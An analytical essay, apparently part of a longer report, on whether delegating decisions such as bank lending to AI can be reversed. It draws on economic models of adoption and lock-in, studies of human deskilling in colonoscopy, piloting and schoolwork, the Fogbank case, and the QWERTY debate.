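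The forty or sixty years are an illustration, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their conclusions, which depend on their assumptions. One assumption that matters especially for delegation is that everyone notices the disaster when it happens. If people had only an even chance of noticing it, twenty years without a noticed disaster should lower their belief that the technology is dangerous to about 15% rather than 8%. A bank that cannot tell which applicants it wrongly refused is in this position, so a record with no known failures should reassure it less.

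Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that η, the chance that a sector is stuck with the technology, doesn't depend on how long the sector has used it. But a lender that automated last month still has its loan officers, while one that automated thirty years ago probably has none who remember the work. If the chance of being stuck starts near zero and rises with use, a short trial is safer than the model implies and long use is more dangerous. They don't explain why a sector would be stuck, though they mention secondary schools, which may be unable to withdraw language models even after learning that the models harm students.

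### If only use reveals the danger

The case for delay also depends on people being able to learn about the technology before anyone uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they accept that early use might speed up learning. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) instead assumes that harm comes to light only through use, and is more likely to do so with wider use, so people learn nothing about it by waiting.

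His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses the share x of the economy that adopts AI. If AI is harmful, the harm surfaces with probability x before the second period begins. Suppose each unit of adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, and harm, if it exists, subtracts 3. Suppose also that a payoff in the second period counts for 0.9 of the same payoff in the first.

Take a 30% chance of harm. In the first period, each unit of adoption is worth 1 − 0.3 × 3, or 0.1, on average. If adoption is reversible, the planner withdraws AI completely when harm surfaces and adopts it everywhere when none does. The second period is then worth (1 − 0.3x) − 3 × 0.3(1 − x), which is 0.1 + 0.6x. After discounting, the two periods together are worth

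0.09 + 0.64x.

This increases up to x = 1, so the planner should adopt completely at once, and most of the gain comes from what the planner learns by doing so.

If adoption is irreversible, the planner can still expand after good news but cannot withdraw after bad news. With probability 0.3x the harm surfaces and the planner has to keep x units running, each at a net loss of 2. That takes 0.6x² off the value of the second period, or 0.54x² after discounting, and the total becomes

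0.09 + 0.64x − 0.54x².

The best choice is now x = 0.64/1.08, or about 59%. A larger first step makes the harm more likely to surface, but it also increases the amount that nobody can withdraw.

At a 40% chance of harm, each unit of adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period. If adoption is reversible, the planner should still adopt fully, because being able to continue only if AI proves safe adds 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 per unit, for a net gain of 0.34. If adoption is irreversible, the planner should not adopt at all. With less than a quarter adopted, the absence of bad news isn't reassuring enough to justify expanding, and each unit loses 0.38 over the two periods. With a larger share x adopted, the payoff is −0.18 + 0.52x − 0.72x², which is negative for every x.

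| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption if nobody can learn | If people learn from use and can withdraw | If people learn from use and cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from maximising the payoff directly. The formula for irreversible adoption in Gans's January 2024 draft gives 77% at a 30% chance of harm and 31% at a 40% chance, but neither figure maximises the payoff in that draft. The error does not affect his conclusion that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, and more so when adoption is reversible. The abstract of the published version, Gans (2025), repeats this conclusion.

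The condition about reversibility is easy to overlook. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a short summary of the argument, concludes that if harms show only in real use, "there is no reason to delay". But in the table, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 30% and cannot withdraw does have a reason to hold back. At 35%, the chance to learn has the opposite effect, raising adoption from zero to 46%.

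Gans accepts that laboratory tests work for some products, such as drugs and building materials, but argues that they work less well where people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but have wider effects once millions of people use it. The same distinction applies to delegating decisions to AI. A bank can test a lending system on old files before any applicant depends on it, but it cannot learn in a laboratory whether its officers will still read files carefully after five years of good recommendations.

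But Gans's assumption that learning rises in proportion to use is too strong for many of these harms. In his model, a trial covering 1% of the economy has a 1% chance of revealing the harm. Suppose a lending system wrongly refuses one applicant in a hundred, and experts can recognise a wrongful refusal. Checking 1,000 decisions would almost certainly find at least one, even if those decisions were a tiny share of all lending. Small trials reveal mistakes of this kind, but not harms that arise only when every bank uses similar systems. And a harm that takes ten years to develop would not appear any sooner under complete adoption.

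A small, long trial is often a better way to learn than complete adoption for a short time. Gans comes close to this view in a magazine article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), which recommends small experiments over a pause in AI development, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) also favours testing in some cases. In its scheme, a regulator either allows an algorithm's release at once or requires a restricted trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the algorithm.

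### A race between learning and lock-in

Gans assumes the planner knows in advance whether adoption can be reversed, but in practice adoption can change that. If all banks automated their lending at once because they could still go back, and stayed automated long enough, their loan officers would retire or find other work, and the reversibility that justified moving fast would disappear.

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, agrees with Gans that policymakers learn by letting people use a technology, but adds that an industry gains political power as it grows. By the time those who want to regulate it know which rules they need, the industry may be strong enough to block them. The growth that reveals the harm therefore also makes it harder to act, a difficulty that the other two models leave out. Callander makes this argument in words and doesn't estimate how fast policymakers learn or how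 fast the industry gains power.

The following illustration, which is not taken from any of these papers, shows what the race means for slow adoption. Suppose that a harm becomes visible at a rate of λ a year, reversal becomes impossible at a rate of κ a year, and neither event affects the other. Until one of them happens, the odds that the harm becomes visible first are λ to κ, so the chance that people see it in time is λ/(λ + κ).

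If harm appears at a rate λ of 0.2 per year and the chance to reverse closes at a rate κ of 0.1 per year, harm takes five years on average to appear and reversal stays possible for ten years on average. People then see the harm in time in 67% of cases. If adoption goes half as fast and both rates halve, that figure stays the same because both average times double. If only κ halves, it rises to 80%.

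| What slower adoption does | λ | κ | Chance of seeing the harm before the way back closes | Chance of seeing it at least two years before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.1 | 67% | 55% |
| Slows learning and lock-in equally | 0.1 | 0.05 | 67% | 60% |
| Slows lock-in only | 0.2 | 0.05 | 80% | 72% |
| Slows learning only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 41% |

Slow adoption improves the chance of seeing harm in time only if it delays lock-in more than it delays learning. The two models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge comes with time, so slower adoption exposes fewer sectors to lock-in without reducing what is learned. Gans assumes that knowledge comes from use, so slower adoption means less is learned. The case in the last row is worse still. It could happen at a bank that stops training loan officers when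 it begins a cautious ten-year trial, because its existing officers will retire on the same dates however few loans the system decides.

The final column offers better support for slow change. People need time to act after they notice a harm, and some of that time doesn't shrink when adoption speeds up. A legislature may need two years to pass a law, and a trainee as long to become a competent loan officer. When both rates halve, the chance of seeing the harm at least two years before the shift becomes irreversible rises from 55% to 60%, a smaller gain than from slowing lock-in alone.

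The constant rates are a simplification, because reversal may stay easy for years and then become impossible within months, as when the last officer retires. Nobody has measured λ or κ for any kind of decision that firms now hand to AI, so the percentages illustrate how the two rates interact and are not forecasts.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly enough for people to adapt. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed economies over decades. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations as separate processes. Methods may advance quickly while adoption lags far behind, because organisations have to change their routines, rules and training. It took decades for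 factory owners to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories around them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed well in its developer's tests but missed about two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. The example supports their claim that careful organisations have good reason to adopt slowly. It also supports Gans, because use in hospitals exposed the problem.

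They do not expect people to hand over control as adoption proceeds. They think more and more human work will consist of instructing, monitoring and checking AI systems, and that firms will have commercial reasons to avoid systems they cannot control. They accept that AI could worsen inequality and concentrate power. Since nobody can predict all such harms, they want governments to invest in resilience, meaning the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it.

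They later narrowed the claim. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explained that by "normal" they did not mean trivial or predictable. Later that year they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several authors from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The two groups agreed that AI which could do nearly everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They also agreed that AI systems must not make important decisions or control critical systems, but this is a recommendation that competing firms may not follow.

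Uneven adoption further supports the argument that a slow shift gives time to learn and correct. If people still decide loans at half of all banks, a bank that regrets automating can hire from those banks, and a regulator can compare the two groups. A shift that takes thirty years preserves these options for much longer than one that takes three, and it keeps some voters and officials familiar with how people do the work. These benefits end once the last banks automate, even if the shift was slow.

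The 2026 figures partly support the claim that adoption is slow. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of US businesses using AI rose by about one percentage point a month between early May and early autumn. At that rate, half of all businesses would be using AI by the end of 2028. That is fast for a new technology, but a firm that uses AI may still be making its own decisions and only taking the AI's advice.

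Agents are a harder test of whether slow adoption gives time to learn and correct, because they act as well as advise. Their use has spread unevenly. In McKinsey's survey only large organisations were expanding their use of agents, and in Anthropic's data only the longest stretches of independent work grew much. But programmers can hand work to an agent by changing a setting, without the kind of redesign that factories needed for electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical comparison is therefore weakest for work that firms already do entirely in software, which includes much of lending, insurance and benefits administration.

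Adoption can also be slow across an economy but fast inside each firm. Suppose that each bank takes one year to automate its lending and lets its loan officers go the year after, and that the banks' start dates are spread evenly over thirty years. The national share of banks with automated lending would rise by only about 3 percentage points a year. But each bank would have only about two years to discover a mistake while it still had its loan officers, unless it had learned from banks that automated earlier.

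## Loss of the human skill needed to take decisions back

A bank that finds a serious fault in its AI lending system can return the decisions to people only if it has people who can judge a loan. Its remaining loan officers may have lost that ability through lack of practice. The bank can also lose the skill by not replacing officers who leave, even if those who stay are as good as ever.

### How skill disappears

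Disuse is the most familiar cause of skill loss. An officer who has spent five years approving a system's recommendations without reading the accounts behind them will probably be slower and less accurate when she has to decide alone.

A skill is also lost if nobody teaches it to beginners. Suppose the bank stops training officers on the day it automates, and its twelve officers are spread evenly over a thirty-year career. One retires every two and a half years, so eight are left after ten years and none after thirty. A test with planted errors would miss this loss, because the remaining officers, if they still read some files, might even catch more errors each year as they gain experience.

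The third cause is the expectation of automation, which can leave a bank short of loan officers even if the system meant to replace them never arrives. If a trainee needs two years to become useful and the bank plans to automate in three, the bank would get only one year of useful work from the trainee. A student choosing a career can make the same calculation. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because he expected AI to outperform them within about five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists ten years later, and would have been short of them if medical schools had taken his advice.

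The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central difficulty in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which includes taking over when the automation fails. These takeovers are rare and require more skill than ordinary work, but the automation has removed the ordinary work in which operators used to practise. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied partly on the skill of operators who had once controlled them by hand, experience that later operators would not have.

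How badly the loss of skill affects a bank depends on how it divides the work. If the system decides the 132 easiest files each day and sends the 12 hardest to an officer, she gets plenty of practice at difficult cases, but a trainee would have no easy files to start on.

### Doctors with and without AI

The most direct evidence on disuse comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those performed without it in the three months after.

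*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations afterwards. The fall was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused all of it, then in about one in seventeen of the later unassisted examinations, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

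Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. Workload might, because busier doctors may have missed more. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. The review adds that the mix of patients or the season could have made a difference.

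The fall was also larger at centres that started with higher detection rates. Perhaps the best doctors had the most skill to lose, but centres whose first three months were unusually good by chance would also tend to do worse in the next three. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure recovery, because the doctors kept using AI in their other examinations throughout the second period.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed thirteen doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. This is a rougher measure than the Polish one, because it relies on the doctor's estimate of size and needs no laboratory test.

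| Share of examinations that found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends down to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a lasting loss of five percentage points.

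Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their trial can't confirm this because they tested no one without AI during the middle phase, so it can't show whether the doctors' skill dipped and recovered or never dipped. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and relied on it little.

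The results for the less experienced doctors are even harder to interpret. On average, about seventeen months passed between their first and last phases, so skill gained through ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also performed no more than 25 examinations in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved trainees' later work, but it is a retrospective study of only six doctors.

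### What pilots forgot

Pilots seem to lose some skills much more easily than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks normally left to the automation, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

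Judging a loan is arguably more like working out where the aircraft is than handling the controls. If so, the pilots' retained skill at the controls gives little reason to expect that bank staff would stay able to judge loans without AI. But Casner and colleagues had no measurements of the same pilots from before they relied on automation, so they could not say how much skill each had lost. They also did not measure recovery, and a few hours of practice might have restored much of the lost skill.

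### Students and volunteers who lose access to AI

Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some school classes access to the AI model GPT-4 while they practised mathematics, then set them an exam without it. Some of these classes had an ordinary chatbot, and others had a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers. Students with the ordinary chatbot did better in practice than students without AI, but scored 17% lower in the exam. Students with the tutor did far better in practice than students without AI, and about as well in the exam.

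The exam loss is less certain than it first seemed. The data contain 2,848 observations, but the researchers assigned AI to whole classes, and only 13 of the 44 classes had the ordinary chatbot. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the results with methods suited to so few classes. If the chatbot made no difference, they found, chance would produce an exam gap that large about one time in nine, compared with one in fifty by the conventional method. They still found gains in practice. Students sat the exam minutes after practising, so the original study did not measure whether any loss lasted or whether students recovered.

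In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In one, volunteers began with three easy fraction problems and then did eleven more. Half the volunteers could use the AI model GPT-5 on those eleven. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it got 71% right, against 77% for people who had worked alone. The gap was wider in a reading comprehension experiment, 76% against 89%, and people who had lost the AI also skipped more questions. In an earlier fractions experiment the scores were 57% and 74%, but its rules for excluding participants had probably removed more weak performers from the group without AI.

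In the second fractions experiment, most people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65% of the last problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups.

The sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, too short for anyone to lose a long-held skill. Part of the gap may have arisen because people with AI missed the practice that the others got from working through the problems. The results are therefore better evidence about how beginners learn than about what experienced loan officers forget. The volunteers' pay did not depend on correct answers, so they also had less reason to persist than an officer whose job is at stake. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and say they don't know whether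 the effect lasts for hours or days.

Other experiments are inconclusive. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, while people who had not asked solved 3.86, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they had it, and the researchers detected no loss of skill afterwards.

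### How fast skill comes back

None of these studies measured both the loss of a skill and its recovery in the same people, which is what a bank planning a reversal would most want to know. Older research on memory gives some grounds for optimism. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that relearning lists of meaningless syllables took him about a third less time than first learning them if he waited a day, and about a fifth less if he waited a month. Meaningful knowledge may last better. Harry Bahrick (1984) tested people up to fifty years after they had studied Spanish at school and found that much of what they still knew after the first few years lasted for decades.

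Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, accept that people who lose a skill to AI should relearn it faster than they first learned it. But they argue that the delay can still be a failure, because a pilot or a doctor may need the skill at the moment the system stops working. The delay matters less in lending, where an applicant can often wait a few weeks while a loan officer gets back into practice.

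Faster relearning helps only people who once had the skill, and a bank whose former officers have all retired would be training beginners.

### A model of nearly irreversible dependence

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that skill lost to AI may be almost impossible to recover. Their model tracks people's skill, H, and the share of their work that they delegate, D. Both run from 0 to 1. Skill changes at the rate

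dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first part of the equation describes learning, and α sets its speed. The factor (1 − D) means that people learn only from work they still do themselves, and (1 − H) slows their learning as they approach full skill. The factor (H + ε) makes learning faster for people who already know more. The small number ε stands for what people can learn from education or training, and without it someone with no skill could never start learning. The second part describes forgetting, which happens at a rate set by β and speeds up as people delegate more.

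If a society removes AI completely, D becomes 0 and the forgetting stops. Relearning then starts about 4.5 times more slowly if skill has fallen to 0.05 than if it is 0.5. With ε at 0.01, the value Park and colleagues use, people learn at a rate of α × 0.06 × 0.95, or 0.057α, from the lower level and α × 0.51 × 0.5, or 0.255α, from the higher one.

In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's ability, K, exceeds their own skill, and when others around them delegate. As they delegate they lose skill, which widens the gap and gives them more reason to delegate. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps and found a sharp threshold at a K of about 0.85. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, at 0.16 when K was 0.90, and at 0.05 when K was 0.95.

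The threshold depends partly on chance. In the equations alone, full human skill remains a stable outcome until K reaches 1. In the simulation, random variation pushes some people into heavy delegation at lower values of K, and others follow them. The result also depends on where people start. In the simulation, they start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate 10% of the work.

Park and colleagues then required the simulated people to do some tasks without AI. With K at 0.9, average skill ended at 0.305 when people did 20% of tasks alone, 92% higher than the 0.159 with no requirement. But people had started at about 0.8, so they still lost more than 60% of their skill, contrary to the claim in the paper's introduction that the 20% rule would preserve most human capability. Only the largest requirement tested, 40% of tasks, kept skill above 0.5, the level that the paper marks as resilient.

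### Problems with the model

The claim of near-irreversibility depends on the assumption that people with little skill can learn only slowly. That may be reasonable for a group with nobody to teach it, but a country that had lost its loan officers could bring in teachers from abroad, use old manuals, and train beginners on past loans whose outcomes are known. Such help would correspond to a larger ε in the model. The table shows how much difference a larger ε makes after a society has removed all AI, using the paper's baseline learning rate of α = 0.05.

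| ε | How many times slower learning is at a skill of 0.05 than at 0.5 | Time to go from 0.05 to 0.8 | Time to go from 0 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 87 | never |
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 82 | 119 |
| 0.10 | 2.1 | 61 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 45 | 49 |

Even with ε at 0.01, recovery is much faster than Park and colleagues claim. Their equation gives about 92 units of time for people to get from no skill to 0.5, not the 2,000 or so they report. The larger figure equals 1/(αε), which ignores that learning speeds up as skill returns. With their baseline rates, people who delegate everything take about 92 units to fall from 0.8 to 0.05, and 82 to climb back without AI. This contradicts their claims that recovery is orders of magnitude slower than the original loss and that a decade of delegation could take centuries to undo.

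In the model, people fail to take decisions back mostly because they are tempted to delegate again. If K is 0.9 and AI returns while people's skill is still below 0.9, delegation starts to grow again. Raising skill from 0.05 to 0.9 takes about 98 units of time, so to prevent this, somebody would have to keep AI out for that long while people did the work worse than the AI could. If AI is better than even the most skilled people, they drift back to delegating however long they have practised. Reversal would then need a lasting rule against delegating as well as a period of retraining.

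People might also use the time that AI frees to become good at something else. Park and colleagues tested this with a version of their model that has two skills. If people spent all the freed time on a skill that AI lacked, their total capability ended slightly higher than before, until AI became good at that skill too. This benefit does little for reversal, because a loan officer who has become an excellent negotiator still cannot judge the loans she stopped reading.

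The evidence for the model is weaker than its list of real cases suggests. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate, β, from studies of doctors, pilots, students and users of satellite navigation, using one figure from each. For colonoscopy, they spread the 21% relative fall in detection over 12 weeks and calculated β as −ln(0.79)/12, or about 0.02 a week. The model would have fitted a fall of 5% or 60% just as well, with a different β. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates leave no spare data to test the model.

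Some of the figures also don't measure what the model uses them to represent. Park and colleagues treat a report that 38% of pilots failed certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill, though the loss would be much smaller if many of them failed narrowly. They treat the 17% exam gap in Bastani's study as forgetting that built up over four sessions, although each exam came minutes after the practice it tested. They also cite the students who had the tutor as evidence about recovery, which the study did not measure.

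A larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. The average across OECD countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues used each country's internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, and their model accounts for about 95% of the variation in scores across 15 countries and seven test rounds. But using the internet is not the same as delegating mathematics, and the scores predate ChatGPT, so they reflect almost no effect of the AI systems that the paper warns about. Changes in teaching or in the pupil population could also have lowered scores. Of the 28-point decline, 17 points came between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes pandemic school closures. Park and colleagues note that the decline began earlier, and accept that their analysis cannot establish its cause.

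They also call the threshold a hypothesis. In their table, GPT-4 had already reached it in March 2023, averaging 0.86 relative to human experts on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. If the 0.85 threshold is real, professions that use such models have been past it for more than three years. This doesn't refute the model, because a simulated step has no fixed length and a collapse could take many steps, but a prediction without a date is hard to test. High exam scores also don't show that an AI system can do a professional's job, so K may be well below what the table suggests.

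### What an organisation knows

A bank could hire twelve excellent loan officers from a rival and still struggle to take lending decisions back from AI systems. The new officers would know how to read accounts, but not why this bank had set each limit, which local valuers it trusted, or which exceptions it had learned to allow. That knowledge is spread across files, routines, and what colleagues know about one another.

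In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) distinguishes a person's loss of skill from an institution's loss of the ability to explain, challenge and revise what it does. An agency may keep a few specialists and a formal appeals process while most of its staff no longer know how to question a decision. Managers may then redesign the work, assuming that staff will rarely need the old judgement. Yao makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often this happens.

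Losing a skill can make it slow and expensive to resume the work, as the US government found when it needed more Fogbank, a classified material, to refurbish its W76 nuclear warheads. It had stopped making Fogbank by the end of the 1980s. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff with the necessary expertise had retired or left. Problems with Fogbank added $69 million to the cost of the refurbishment programme and delayed it by at least a year.

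According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the first attempts to remake Fogbank failed, even after engineers had reconstructed the old process, because modern purification removed an essential impurity from one of the ingredients. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so fuller records would have saved time but could not have explained its importance.

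The engineers eventually made the material again, so the loss was expensive but not strictly irreversible. It happened because the government stopped production, not because of automation, but a bank could lose knowledge in a similar way. Suppose its officers used to phone every applicant to confirm an appointment, and the calls deterred fraudsters without anyone at the bank realising it. This effect would not be recorded in the lending manual. If the bank later rebuilt its loan department from the manual and booked appointments online, it would discover that the calls had prevented fraud only after its losses rose.

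## Switching costs and competition between firms

The cost to a bank of taking lending decisions back from an AI system depends partly on what other banks have done. Even if the bank still employs capable loan officers, going back may be too expensive if its auditors and software suppliers have adapted to automated lending and its competitors answer applicants within minutes.

### How one adoption encourages the next

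AI lending could have increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more attractive as more banks adopt it. A supplier whose system runs at fifty banks hears about more of its mistakes than a supplier with five customers, and can correct them for everyone. Economists call this learning by using. As adoption spreads, makers of accounting software have more reason to produce files that lending systems can read, and colleges start to teach people how to supervise such systems, so the next bank to automate can hire trained staff. Credit agencies and auditors may reorganise their services around automated files, and then charge extra to a bank whose officers still want a phone call and a written report.

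The same thing happened with railways. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, points out that a track gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting lines use it.

Other technologies become less attractive as they spread. The economist Brian Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive once builders have used the best dam sites (*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, 1983). AI lending would have a similar problem if demand from banks pushed up the price of computing.

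### A market decided by early chance

When technologies with increasing returns compete, chance events can decide which one takes over, and the winner may not be the better one. Arthur (1989) showed this with a simple model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

Suppose new banks open one at a time. Each chooses either automated lending or loan officers who use AI only for advice, and never switches. City banks naturally prefer automation and country banks prefer officers. Each new bank is equally likely to be a city bank or a country bank. The table gives the value of each choice to a new bank.

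| | Automated lending | Loan officers |
|---|---|---|
| City bank | 10 + number of banks already automated | 7.5 + number of banks already using officers |
| Country bank | 7.5 + number of banks already automated | 10 + number of banks already using officers |

At first every bank follows its own preference. But once automation is three banks ahead, its lead adds 3 to its value, which outweighs a country bank's 2.5 preference for officers. From then on, country banks automate too, so the lead grows and no new bank chooses officers. If officers get three banks ahead first, every later bank chooses officers instead.

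Before any bank opens, each way of lending has an even chance of winning. If the first bank is a city bank, automation's chance rises to two thirds, and if the second is too, it rises to five sixths. On average, the contest is over by the time nine banks have opened. The two ways of lending are equally good in every run, so which one wins depends only on the order in which the banks open.

The strength of banks' preferences also matters. If city banks chose officers only when officers were six banks ahead, while country banks still chose automation when it was three banks ahead, automation would win two times in three from an equal start.

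To see how banks can end up with the worse option, suppose instead that all banks are alike. Automated lending is worth 10 to a bank, plus 1 for each bank already using it. Lending by loan officers is worth 8, plus 2 for each bank already using them. The first bank chooses automation, and so does every bank after it. The twentieth bank gets 29, but it would have got 46 if all twenty had chosen loan officers.

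A subsidy of just over 2 would have persuaded the first bank to choose officers. The twentieth bank would need more than 21, and even if it accepted, the next bank would get 29 from automation and 10 from officers. Arthur concluded that small subsidies cannot bring back an option that has lost, but large ones may shift the whole market the other way.

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online explanation of the model, calls the decisive lead "a point of no return". The lead can't be reversed in the model because banks never reconsider their choice, but a real bank can replace its system. Arthur's result also depends on popularity continuing to add value. If a lead could never add more than 2 to the value of either option in the first example, no bank would abandon its own preference and both kinds of lending would survive. An AI system that learns most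 of what it can from its first million loans might gain little from the next million, in which case banks that prefer loan officers could keep using them.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example of a market supposedly stuck with a bad option is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. By 1880 there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs that avoided this jamming soon offered more sensible layouts. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

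David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use, so each choice of QWERTY made the next more likely. Typists also found it hard to relearn, while manufacturers could change a machine's keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

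David argued that the industry had standardised on the wrong system. His main evidence was a set of US Navy experiments in the 1940s with the Dvorak keyboard, a layout patented in 1932. They suggested that retraining typists would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this evidence in their 1990 article *The Fable of the Keys*. They pointed out that August Dvorak was connected with the Navy research and that a 1956 government test found no advantage in retraining typists. If they are right, QWERTY still holds its position because of history, but typists lose little by using it.

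Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, then made a more general objection. It is easy to show that an early choice shaped a later outcome, they argue, and much harder to show that the outcome is inefficient. They separate three situations that people often confuse:

- An early choice lasts but does no harm, as when two options were equally good.
- The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that when they made it. People regret it in hindsight, although it was a reasonable decision.
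- A better outcome was feasible and people had the information to recognise it, either at the time or later, but they did not bring it about.

Liebowitz and Margolis consider only the last of these a market failure. They illustrate the difference with the contest between two video recorder formats, VHS and Beta. If Beta had turned out to be better only after VHS had won, buyers would have been unlucky. But if most buyers had preferred Beta all along, and each chose VHS without knowing that the others felt the same, they would have made an avoidable mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis deny that VHS was notably inferior, though the online explanation of Arthur's model cites it as an example of an inferior product winning.

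Liebowitz and Margolis also set a demanding standard for what counts as feasible. If getting all users to change formats together would cost more than they would gain, they conclude that keeping the old format is efficient. If the change would be worthwhile, they expect the potential gains to motivate people to look for a way to arrange it. Defenders of David can reply that such arrangements do not always appear. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a page of notes on the debate, describes how an old technology can persist because nobody gains by switching alone, even though everyone would gain by switching together.

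### When a bank's lock-in is avoidable

When judging a bank that dismissed its loan officers and now regrets it, it helps to distinguish bad luck from avoidable mistakes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that returning to loan officers costs $150,000 after they have all left but $30,000 while some are still practicing. Keeping a few officers then saves the bank $120,000 if it needs to go back. If the bank puts the chance of that at 5% a year, keeping them is worth about $6,000 a year.

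A bank that could have kept its officers for 4 a year but did not made an avoidable mistake. If keeping them would have cost 8, letting them go was a reasonable choice, even if the bank's system fails badly the next year. In both cases the bank ends up with no officers and would find it expensive to go back, so being stuck does not by itself show that a bank chose badly.

This calculation leaves out the applicants. If the officers would also have prevented harm to applicants worth an average of 3 a year, keeping the officers would have been worth 9, and the second bank's choice was right for the bank but wrong for society. Liebowitz and Margolis's definition allows for this because it counts an action's total social benefit, though someone would have had to know about the harm at the time.

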